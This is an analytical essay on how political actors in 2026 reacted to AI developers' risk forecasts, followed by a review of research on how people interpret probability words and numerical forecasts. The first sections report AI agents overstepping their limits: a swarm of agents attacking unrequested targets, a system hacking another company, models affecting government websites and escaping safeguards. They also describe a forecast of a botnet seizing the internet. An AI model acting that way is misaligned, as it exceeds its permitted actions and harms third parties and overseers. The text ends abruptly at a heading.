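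### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday, 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to touch. He also made what was probably the month's most specific capability forecast. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a "persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He described the event fairly clearly and gave a window that closes in September 2027, but no probability.

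He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work permanently inside each company, which Anthropic would accept at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help because some agreements between competitors may break antitrust law.

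President Trump had already told reporters that extinction didn't concern him. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that on Sunday he attributed the new warnings to "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen". On Monday he wrote on his social network of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, mocked Amodei by name and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The posts reproduced in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) mention no probability or date.

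He did agree with the insiders that AI would matter enormously. "Whoever wins AI — wins!", he wrote. A government that expects powerful AI soon has a reason to slow down if it fears losing control, and a reason to hurry if it fears China. In 2025, Anthropic had presented its forecast date to officials mostly as part of the case for American victory. Clark opened his testimony by saying that America could win the race, adding that safety also had to be right. Officials who accepted the date and the idea of a race in 2025 could reject Amodei's conclusion in 2026 without changing their minds about either.

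Some other Republicans were less dismissive than Trump but did not support a slowdown. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down without using Washington to restrain their competitors. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, agreed, though he wanted a summit with the heads of the labs and told CNN that he favoured a "partnership" with them (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). But Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan and a Trump ally, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. That warning included a time window and a recent incident but no probability.

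### "Panic-inducing commentary"

On 5 October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei criticizing his "alarmist approach". Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Moreno said investors were discussing a valuation close to $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue. He wrote that he did not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning them that the product might lead to their extinction. *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reported that the letter quoted Coxon, Hubinger's "more than 10%" and an estimate by Amodei of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

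In these reports, Moreno was the only lawmaker responding to the September warnings who repeated the percentages, and he used them to criticize the people who had given them. In the passages Stan quoted, he took the estimates as proof that Amodei's "instinct is to wreak havoc" on public debate, and he wanted to hear more about how AI could protect the country. He didn't argue there that the estimates were too high. He cited only the 25%, whereas Scribner had reported Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25%. Moreno may have had a different remark in mind.

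Suspicion of the insiders' motives was common by then. Basu reported that Trump's allies in venture capital saw the alarms as a ploy by the dominant companies to lock in favorable rules. Burke opened an Associated Press story, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, by asking what the companies had to gain. Self-interest is a more plausible motive for executives than for Coxon, who gave up his shares to speak. But VandeHei and Allen, who had talked with dozens of people inside the companies over several months, found them increasingly frightened in private as well.

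Democrats were suspicious too. In the week of Moreno's letter, senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to members of Trump's cabinet about a June executive order that had created a voluntary review of new frontier models. *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarized their account, which relied on press reports. According to that account, a May draft would have required companies to submit to a 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of restricted testing, and would have let officials block a model they judged too dangerous. Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the review became voluntary. If the account is right, Anthropic was resisting a compulsory review four months before its chief executive asked governments to require outside evaluators. He may have changed his mind over the summer,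 as he said he had about the pace of development. Still, officials were bound to compare the company's warnings about risk with its earlier objections to the rules.

Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that the impatience had spread by late October. Lawmakers told her that AI executives swung between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in a single appearance. Amodei's September essay, which begins with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, is a fair example. But the people Curi quoted by name had other complaints. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, thought the industry was failing to sell the public on AI's value. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, objected to billionaires deciding what was safe, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, objected to the industry's political money. Curi's report is decent evidence that both parties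 distrusted AI executives, but the evidence that they were tired of forecasts is limited to Moreno's letter and remarks by people Curi didn't name.

Administration officials had a more concrete grievance. Amodei had attended a meeting with Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites, and the company told officials about them only on 8 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. A developer that discloses incidents late gives officials less reason to believe its forecasts for 2028.

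### The same warnings as grounds for law

Sanders and Casar drew the opposite conclusion to Moreno's. "This is an emergency," Casar wrote the day after Coxon resigned, asking Congress to hold hearings and pass the ban. In late November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, that employees increasingly feared their strongest models could not be safely released. Mills (2026) collected the responses in *Democrats sound alarm on AI, call for action after Axios reporting*. Kelly wanted "independent examiners in these companies, now", which is close to what Amodei had proposed. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called waiting until next year indefensible when "the risks are imminent and the alarm is nearly universal". Sanders again demanded a pause.

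These senators argued that the people who know most are afraid. They quoted no probability, and their argument works without one, but only if the insiders are sincere and well informed, which Moreno and Sacks doubted. Schatz's "imminent" is also stronger than Hubinger's "within the next decade" or Marks's "could happen in the next few years". VandeHei and Allen had written in September that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat.

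### Forecasts or incidents?

Warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Hinton had made headlines for years without putting extinction on Congress's agenda, but Coxon, who was much less famous, succeeded. In *Push for AI regulation mounts*, Kahn (2026) passed on a colleague's explanation that reports of the Hugging Face attack and similar episodes, along with people's own experience of AI agents, had made it respectable to talk about losing control of AI. Kahn added that the companies' approaching stock offerings probably helped. The account is plausible but can't be tested, because an election was also two months away and AI had become much more capable.

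The order of events is stronger evidence of what prompted officials to act. Sanders threatened legislation, Casar began writing to Anthropic, and the two announced their ban, all before Coxon resigned. The voluntary review of new models began even earlier, so it can't have been a response to the September warnings or the July attack. In August, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, was already criticizing how the administration ran the review. Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, did open an investigation of OpenAI in the week Coxon resigned, but ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) tied it to OpenAI's system hacking another AI company.

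Luna's call for a special session, Rogers's change of mind, Moreno's letter and much of the talk about a select committee followed directly from the warnings. Even in these cases, the effect of the warnings is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack, because Amodei offered the attack as evidence for his forecast and Rogers was responding to both.

Incidents also led officials to make more specific demands. On 27 October three senior House Democrats, Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, wrote to Anthropic and four other companies. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, reported that they wanted a list by 11 November of every known case of a model escaping control or getting around its safeguards. They wanted notice of later cases within 48 hours, or 24 if critical infrastructure was involved. On the same day Warren wrote to Amodei about the risks disclosed in Anthropic's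 stock offering documents and asked whether the company's safety controls matched what its models could do. Moreno had seen the combination of a share sale and a warning as a reason for Amodei to talk less about danger, whereas Warren asked him to say more by 3 November.

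## How do readers interpret "likely", "could" and other probability words?

Most of the forecasts that officials heard in 2025 and 2026 expressed probability in words. Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will be built" by January 2029 and also that it "could emerge" much sooner, and Schatz called the risks "imminent". Such words convey a probability only if the writer and reader attach roughly the same number to them. Studies of intelligence analysts, weather forecasters and thousands of ordinary readers have found that people mostly don't.

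### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that had approved the wording, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds.

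Kent, who told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), then put the same question to the other members of the board. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. This troubled him more than the planner's misreading, because the board had worked on the text together without noticing that they disagreed. Members who thought an attack improbable had approved the same judgment as members who expected one. The same could easily happen at an AI company whose researchers and policy staff settle on "could" for a government submission.

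Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to tie phrases to numbers. They began with eleven phrases but switched to five because intelligence evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. "Almost certain" meant 93% (± about 6 points), "probable" 75% (±12), "chances about even" 50% (±10), "probably not" 30% (±10) and "almost certainly not" 7% (±5).

Kent's scale of probability words left out "possible". He wanted analysts to use it only for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate. In a race with ten horses, he wrote, it is possible that any of them will win, "even the one with three legs". He therefore banned phrases such as "serious possibility", which imply odds without specifying them. His list of acceptable synonyms for "possible" includes "may", "might" and "could", so under his scheme a forecast that something "could" happen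 by 2027 gives no probability.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought that putting numbers on probability words gave language a false precision. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, so a writer who chooses words carefully may still fail to convey the intended odds. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. The CIA later wrote in an introductory note to his essay that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

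### How much one word covers

Kent's story shows that people can read the same phrase differently. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (1986), the psychologists Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues also measured the range of probabilities a word covers for one person. They showed people pairs of spinners, discs with a sector whose size represented a probability, and asked which spinner better fitted a word such as "doubtful" or "likely", and by how much. From the answers they drew a curve for each person and word, with a value of zero at probabilities the word doesn't fit at all and one at those it fits perfectly. In a separate task, the curves correctly predicted which of two words people would choose to describe a given spinner, so they probably reflect how each person used the words. The curves differed a great deal between people, but each person's own curves were stable.

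The researchers also asked each person for the lowest and highest probability that a word could mean. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995), written later by two of the researchers, reports that the typical person's range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 points wide for "possible". Someone who hears that an event is "possible" may therefore not know whether that means 20% or 60%, even by their own understanding of the word.

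Even the shape of the curve varies from person to person. In a 1990 experiment that Wallsten and Budescu describe, about two-thirds of the curves for "unlikely" peaked at a probability above zero, and a quarter peaked at zero. For people in the second group, "unlikely" best describes an event that almost never happens, while the others might use it for an event with a one-in-five chance.

People also choose different words to express probabilities. When twenty people in another experiment described eleven spinner probabilities in their own words, they used 111 phrases. Some phrases, such as "fair chance", aren't on the usual lists of probability words. According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told John F. Kennedy in 1961 that a CIA plan to topple Cuba's government had a "fair chance" of success. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked people at a workshop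 what the phrase meant, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

### A published key helps only a little

The obvious remedy is to publish a key that gives each term a probability range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments, defines "virtually certain" as a probability above 99%, "very likely" as above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "about as likely as not" as 33% to 66%, "unlikely" as below 33%, "very unlikely" as below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as below 1%.

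In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the intended probability and the lowest and highest values it might have. One group had no key to the panel's probability phrases, and a second could open the key at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence, either the panel's full range or a narrower one within it.

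In the two groups whose sentences contained no numbers, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, below the panel's minimum of 90%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the panel's maximum of 10%. A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, which leaves more than a 30% chance that the event won't happen, while the panel's definition leaves at most 10%. Having the key available made readers' estimates slightly more accurate. Printing the numbers in the sentences helped more. It moved the median to 90% for "very likely" and 17% for "very unlikely", and cut the share of estimates outside the panel's ranges from 53% to 41%.

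The result for "very unlikely" may exaggerate the problem. The researchers had reversed the wording of some sentences to balance the design, so that one described it as very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Readers could have misread the double negative as well as the phrase.

A much larger study found the same pattern. Budescu (2016) told the panel in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that he and his colleagues had collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. With only the key, 27% of readers gave estimates that matched the panel's meaning, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. With numbers beside the words, 40% did. For "very likely", the share rose from about 19% to 37%. The numbers also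 made readers of different languages agree more closely, which matters for any forecast that several governments will read.

Oddly, most people still misinterpreted the words even when the sentence defined them. Budescu told SciDev.Net that some may have been unable to suppress their own views about climate change. Another reason is that the panel's definitions don't match how people normally use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) worked out the ranges that best fit how Americans in the same survey used the words without any context.

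| Phrase | IPCC definition | Range that best fits American readers' usage |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |

A second method put the bottom of "very likely" even lower, at 65%. When Ho and colleagues compared British and Australian readers' estimates with these ranges instead of the panel's, the share that matched rose from about a quarter to between 40% and 50%. A dictionary built from ordinary usage therefore matches readers' estimates better than one written by a committee, but at least half of the estimates still fall outside its ranges.

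Clark's "a likely chance (60%+)" puts a number beside the word, the format that did best in these experiments. He needed the number because 60% is too low to count as "likely" in a climate report but well within the range that Americans give the word.

People who misread a probability word usually don't know it. The State Department planner would have gone on believing that an attack on Yugoslavia was improbable if he hadn't happened to ask. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, cites evidence that people's sense of whether they have communicated successfully is unrelated to whether they have. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped write one of the panel's summaries, told SciDev.Net that he saw no reason to change anything, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and raised no serious objection. But policymakers who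 had misunderstood the descriptions might not have known to object. Officials who regularly read such reports might do better than the people in the climate experiments, most of whom were members of the public. Dhami and Mandel report that security practitioners also interpret probability words as closer to the middle of the scale than intended, though they are not quite the same group as those officials.

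### The same word in a different sentence

The US National Weather Service lets its forecasters use "chance" for rain only when the probability is 30%, 40% or 50%. This training did not fix the word's meaning outside weather. Forecasters asked about medical events read "chance" as 39% on average for a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and as 18% for a flu shot having life-threatening effects. They adjusted the word's meaning because sprains are common and deadly reactions to flu shots are rare. Wallsten and Budescu, who describe this experiment, concluded that the meanings of probability words "cannot be legislated".

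The base rate, or how often events of that kind usually happen, therefore affects what a word conveys. Readers also seem to take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse. *Lost in Translation?*, a comparison of how Chinese and British readers understand the climate panel's terms, cites two studies that found this. The evidence for this effect is less clear than for base rates. Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, which makes the two effects hard to separate in medical examples, and cancer patients in one study read the same words the same way whether the side effect was illness or death.

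For forecasts of powerful AI, the two effects would work in opposite directions. The lack of precedent should lower the probability that officials read into "likely", while the possible harm should raise it. None of these experiments used forecasts about AI, so we can't easily tell which effect is larger. An official's existing opinion probably matters more than either. An official who already thinks the industry exaggerates can interpret "likely" as 40% without feeling that they have rejected the forecast.

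Phrases that stand for the same probability can also direct readers' attention to different outcomes. "Unlikely" makes people think about an event not happening, while "a small chance" makes them think about it happening. In eight experiments with 4,150 people, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, found that readers saw less scientific agreement behind an outcome when a phrase like "unlikely" described it. Kent had noticed that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" is accurate on his scale but sounds much more dismissive than the writer intends. Clark's 30% for 2027 could fairly have been summarized as "unlikely by the end of 2027", but that wording might have led a minister to stop reading.

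### Speakers like words and listeners like numbers

People often prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. In *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, Erev and Cohen (1990) asked basketball experts to give the chances of future events in games, and asked other people to make decisions using those opinions. The experts preferred to give their opinions in words, but the decision makers preferred to receive numbers. Erev and Cohen called this the preference paradox, because the same person often has both preferences. According to Wallsten and Budescu, 47% of the decision makers did. In a later survey of 442 students, 65% preferred to use words when telling others a probability, 70% preferred to be told in numbers, and 35% had both preferences. Almost none preferred to give numbers and receive words.

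The students' reasons were sensible. They found words easier and more natural, and numbers more precise. Many said they would switch to numbers if their evidence was solid or the occasion was important enough. A forecast to a government seems important enough, but the evidence behind it is rarely solid, so a developer could have reason to use either words or numbers.

People may also choose words over numbers to protect themselves. Ho and colleagues note that numbers can expose errors in judgment and make people more accountable for them, and Dhami and Mandel point out that a speaker who used words can keep their credibility after a prediction fails. Companies that write "could" may be protecting themselves in this way or may be writing as most people do, and an official can't tell which from the wording alone.

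Wallsten and Budescu had the same people make judgments in words and in numbers, and the quality was about equal. They were testing the argument that people reason better in words and that asking for a number makes them give a false one. People did choose the middle of the scale more often when answering in numbers, perhaps because 50% is easy to defend whatever happens. An official who hears "about 50%" should therefore ask whether the forecaster has weighed the evidence and found it balanced, or has no idea.

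### "Will", "expect" and "could"

The best evidence on the verbs that developers use is an old survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which appeared alongside Kent's essay. Wark asked people to give a percentage for each of 41 expressions. He received replies from 240 intelligence analysts and from 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, who got a shorter list. The table gives the most common answer for some of the expressions and the share of people whose answer was within ten percentage points of it.

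| Expression | Analysts | Policy officers |
|---|---|---|
| will | 100% (91% agreed) | 100% (91% agreed) |
| expect | 80% (64%) | not asked |
| likely | 70% (83%) | not asked |
| believe | 70% (55%) | 70% (54%) |
| may | 50% (73%) | not asked |
| could | 50% (60%) | 50% (56%) |
| serious possibility | 60% (49%) | 70% (55%) |

Thirteen years after the Yugoslavia estimate, "serious possibility" was still one of the least useful phrases on the list. Analysts' answers ranged from about 25% to 95%. When policy officers and analysts differed on a phrase, the policy officers usually gave the lower number. For example, their most common answer for "highly likely" was 80%, while the analysts' was 90%.

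"Will" is the clearest of the verbs. Nine in ten people in both groups took it to mean a probability of 90% or more. Adding a claim of certainty may even weaken it. In *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, Teigen and Juanchich (2024) found across nine studies with 2,784 people that readers often trusted a plain statement more than the same statement with "certain" added. In one study, 58% thought a man who simply stated a driving distance was more confident than one who said he was certain of it. Anthropic's submission uses a plain "will" in its introduction but puts "We believe" before a nearly identical sentence in its conclusion. When Wark tested sentences of the form "we believe ... will not be", the most common answer was 80%. A reader could therefore infer a probability of about 100% from the introduction and 80% from the conclusion, for the same event and deadline.

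"We expect" is weaker and vaguer. Kent hoped readers would take it, like "probably", to mean around 75%. The most common answer in Wark's survey was 80%, but about a third of the analysts gave answers more than ten points away from that. By these figures, a typical reader would take the statement on Anthropic's website that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 to mean a probability of roughly 80%.

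The 50% for "could" is misleading because when someone ticked several adjacent percentages, Wark recorded the average. A person who thought "could" covers everything from 10% to 90% was therefore recorded as 50%. Some people recorded at 50% surely meant even odds, while others meant that the word gives no odds. Kent also noted that "could" sometimes describes an ability, as in "the Soviets could develop" a certain radar, without suggesting that they are doing so. Clark's "could be buildable" combines both meanings by describing a possible ability. Kent asked analysts to avoid such doubling, as in "it might be possible for".

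Readers may take "can" or "could" as a prediction. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed people figures for products such as laptop batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and asked them to complete sentences. People wrote that the battery "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but "can" last 3.5, often adding "up to". They used "can" for the most extreme outcome, which was also improbable, but readers took such statements to describe something probable. "As soon as" works on dates much as "up to" works on battery life. If a developer writes that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026", an official may plan for that date even if the developer meant it only as the earliest date worth mentioning. This extrapolates from "can" to "could" and from batteries to AI, though Ord suspects something similar about how people hear "4 years".

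Readers also interpret vague time frames differently. When Wark asked what "next few years" meant, about a third of respondents chose two to five years, slightly fewer chose two to four, and a fifth chose two to three. Anthropic's phrase "in the coming years", from July 2025, is similarly vague.

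## How do officials respond to numerical probabilities?

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Cuba plan a "fair chance", having agreed among themselves on about 30%. According to *Value of Precision*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the general who wrote the document expected readers to take the phrase as "not too good", but President Kennedy took it as favourable odds. The number would have prevented this mistake, but intelligence agencies have long worried that numbers cause worse mistakes. In a 2007 estimate, US agencies wrote that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone percentages in its reports.

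### Do numbers create an illusion of rigour?

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this worry in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, using 407 national security officials at two military colleges and 3,017 members of the public. About three in five of the officials were American officers around the rank of colonel. The rest were foreign officers and civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

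In the first experiment, 208 of the officials and 1,458 members of the public read about three proposed operations: a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Half, chosen at random, read the chances in words, and the other half read them in percentages. In one version of the rescue, analysts thought it "likely" (or 65%) that the hostages were in a certain compound, and "very likely" (or 80%) that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there. Other versions made the odds better or worse. People then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

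Friedman and colleagues did not find that numerical probabilities made people keener to act or less interested in waiting, as might happen if numbers created an illusion of rigour. They also did not find that numbers exaggerated people's reactions by making good odds look better and bad odds worse. Among the public, support for acting was 0.45 points lower with percentages, and interest in waiting was higher.

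The evidence is weaker for officials. Their support fell by only 0.10 points on average, which could easily be chance. Only one of the nine combinations of operation and odds showed a clear drop, of 0.92 points, and one such result in nine would not be very surprising by chance. But that combination was the hostage rescue with 65% odds, and the other 199 officials considered only that case. Among them, percentages cut support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. So percentages made officials more cautious about the hostage rescue, and there is no sign that they made officials bolder about any operation.

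Friedman and colleagues don't know whether the extra caution came from thinking harder about the risks or from a dislike of acting on numbers. Arithmetic may have contributed. Someone given percentages can multiply 65% by 80% and see that the raid has only a 52% chance of saving the hostages, which isn't possible with "likely" and "very likely". Together, those two phrases may sound more encouraging than 52%.

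Both versions of the text also stressed that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information, so the experiment tested numbers that came with a warning. AI forecasts often reach officials without their warnings, as when Clark's "60%+" became "60%", and a bare percentage might still look more scientific than it is.

### When people have to produce the number

The second experiment, unlike Wallsten and Budescu's comparison, gave some support to the idea that people judge probabilities better in words than in numbers. The 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public estimated probabilities for 35 questions about world affairs. Thirty had answers the researchers could check at the time, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and five were forecasts. Some people answered in percentages, and others chose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain".

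Friedman and colleagues converted both sets of answers to a common scale and gave each person a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement was true, 0 if it was false). Lower scores are better, and misplaced certainty raises the score sharply. Giving 90% to a false statement scores 0.81, while giving it 60% scores 0.36.

Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases, or 6% to 17% worse under other scoring methods. They scored worse because they were overconfident. Their percentages were 26 points from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for the phrases once converted to numbers. People who wanted to sound fairly sure seem to have started from certainty and adjusted down to 90% or 95%, while "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%. The least accurate officials accounted for most of the gap,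 and among the more accurate half the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Training may correct much of this. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that 1,894 national security officials were also overconfident, but that two minutes of training significantly improved their estimates. The 2017 paper also cites a large study of real intelligence assessments in which professional analysts were, if anything, underconfident. A company with practised forecasters could therefore give a government numbers without worrying much about this bias. But an executive pressed by a senator for a percentage during a hearing is in much the same position as the untrained participants.

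### How people misread a percentage

People can understand the number in a forecast but not what it is a percentage of. In a 2005 study, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked passers-by in New York and four European cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. To a meteorologist, it means that rain follows on three out of ten days with conditions like today's. New York was the only city where most people chose that meaning. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain over 30% of the area.

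Forecasts of automated AI research can lead to the same mistake. Anthropic's 26% is the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, while Clark's 60% is the probability of fully automated research by the end of 2028. An official who sees both figures in one briefing could easily conclude that AI will be doing 60% of the research by 2028, which is a much milder prediction than Clark's.

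People also neglect the time window. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner describe asking some volunteer forecasters for the chance that the Syrian government would fall in the next three months, and others for the chance that it would fall in the next six. Ordinary volunteers gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. The best forecasters gave 15% and 24%, which is roughly consistent, since a 15% risk in each three-month period implies about 28% over six months. These people were making forecasts rather than listening to them, but a listener who ignores the window would likewise treat "10% within a decade" and "10% this year" as similar warnings. A developer who gives probabilities for two dates, as Clark did, makes the window harder to overlook.

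Research supports the suspicion that "about 50%" sometimes means "no idea." Friedman and Zeckhauser cite a 1999 paper by Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, on people's tendency to answer 50/50 when a question is complicated, regardless of the evidence. They also cite an analysis of intelligence estimates in which the 50% forecasts were especially inaccurate. Kokotajlo's 50% was a strong claim about an unprecedented event, and a senator who took it to mean "no idea" would have missed that.

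The first number people hear can also pull their own estimates towards it, even when it is irrelevant. In a classic experiment published in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. An insider's forecast is relevant, so it ought to influence officials somewhat, but a ministry that wants an independent estimate from its own analysts would do well to collect it before the company's briefing.

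Finally, people tend to hear a number above 50% as a prediction that the event will happen, and to blame the forecaster if it doesn't. The best evidence comes from *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019). In two experiments, 859 Americans and Canadians imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser said a substantial rise was "likely" or "unlikely", or gave a percentage (70% or 20% in one experiment, 75% or 25% in the other). In the story, they bought the stock if the chance was high, didn't if it was low, and then learned what had happened.

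Participants rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame he deserved, and how far they would trust him in future. In the larger experiment, these ratings combined into an average credibility score of 5.5 when the more probable outcome occurred and 2.6 when it didn't. A single unlikely outcome roughly halved the adviser's credibility, although a forecaster who says "75%" expects the other outcome one time in four. The ratings depended on whether the adviser's apparent advice had worked out, though he had never made a recommendation. Once Collins and Mandel allowed for this, the mathematical accuracy of each forecast had no bearing on the ratings.

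Clark can expect similar treatment if 2028 ends without automated AI research, even though he gave that outcome about a 40% chance. Officials who had spent no money based on his forecast might be more forgiving than people who imagined losing their savings. Collins and Mandel suggest that experts separate forecasts from advice, giving the forecast as a number and the advice as an argument.

### Do numbers or words survive a miss better?

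Earlier experiments had suggested that forecasters should use numbers. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people about a volcanologist who said it was "unlikely" that lava would travel 3.5 kilometres, gave it a "20% likelihood", or did both. Participants were then told that the lava had travelled that far. The volcanologist lost credibility in all three cases, most after saying only "unlikely" and least after giving only the number.

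Combining a word with a number helped only when the number came first. "20% likelihood (unlikely)" did almost as well as the number alone, while "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" did significantly worse. Jenkins and colleagues think that "unlikely" directs people's attention to the event not happening, so it feels like a contradiction when the event happens. The climate experiments described earlier showed that putting a number beside a word helps people understand the word. When a forecast uses both for an improbable event, the number should probably come first.

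A second experiment gave 243 people stories about a flood and a forest fire, and a range of "10–30%" protected the forecaster's reputation as well as "20%" did. A third, with 246 people, found no significant difference between that range and the narrower "15–25%". The format did not affect whether people chose to evacuate, and it had no consistent effect on how much they would pay for insurance. The format may therefore affect what people think of a forecaster more than what they do.

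Collins and Mandel confirmed the advantage of numbers but found that it holds only in one of four situations.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", 20% or 25% | Numbers keep more credibility | The word earns more credibility |
| "Likely", 70% or 75% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

*Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier study by Jenkins and her colleagues, also found no difference between words and numbers when a "likely" event failed to happen. A developer who gives an early date a low probability therefore has a selfish reason to use a number, because a word will look worse if the event does happen early. Above 50%, neither format offers much protection if the event doesn't happen.

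### Does a range cost trust?

Developers may fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments on this question with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others also saw a sentence saying the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. Average trust in the figure was 4.52 out of 7 without any caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop with the range was small enough to be due to chance.

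Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure slightly, by about a quarter as much as the sentence did, and made almost no difference to trust in the people who had produced it. The researchers then ran a test with 1,531 readers of an unemployment article on the BBC News website. Giving the rate as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" made the figure seem less certain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. The word "estimated" alone had no detectable effect.

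Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. When people read that 17% of infected patients in their seventies needed hospital care, adding "(range between 10% and 34%)" lowered their trust in the figure by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale but did not lower their trust in its source. A sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in both. In a second study, of 2,309 British adults, adding a wide range (371 to 1,081) to a forecast of about 591 deaths a day in the coming week did not lower trust in the forecast or the forecasters. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another pandemic study in which a range lowered people's general trust in scientists.

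A developer who thinks the chance is between 40% and 70% is probably better off saying so than writing "60%, though this is very uncertain". But the studies behind this advice mostly tested ranges around quantities, such as deaths or jobs, and only Jenkins and colleagues tested one around a probability. People also seem to pay little attention to how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the width of the range around an unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was barely changed. An official may not realize that a forecast with a wide range is shaky unless the developer also explains why the range is wide.

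### The bin Laden estimates

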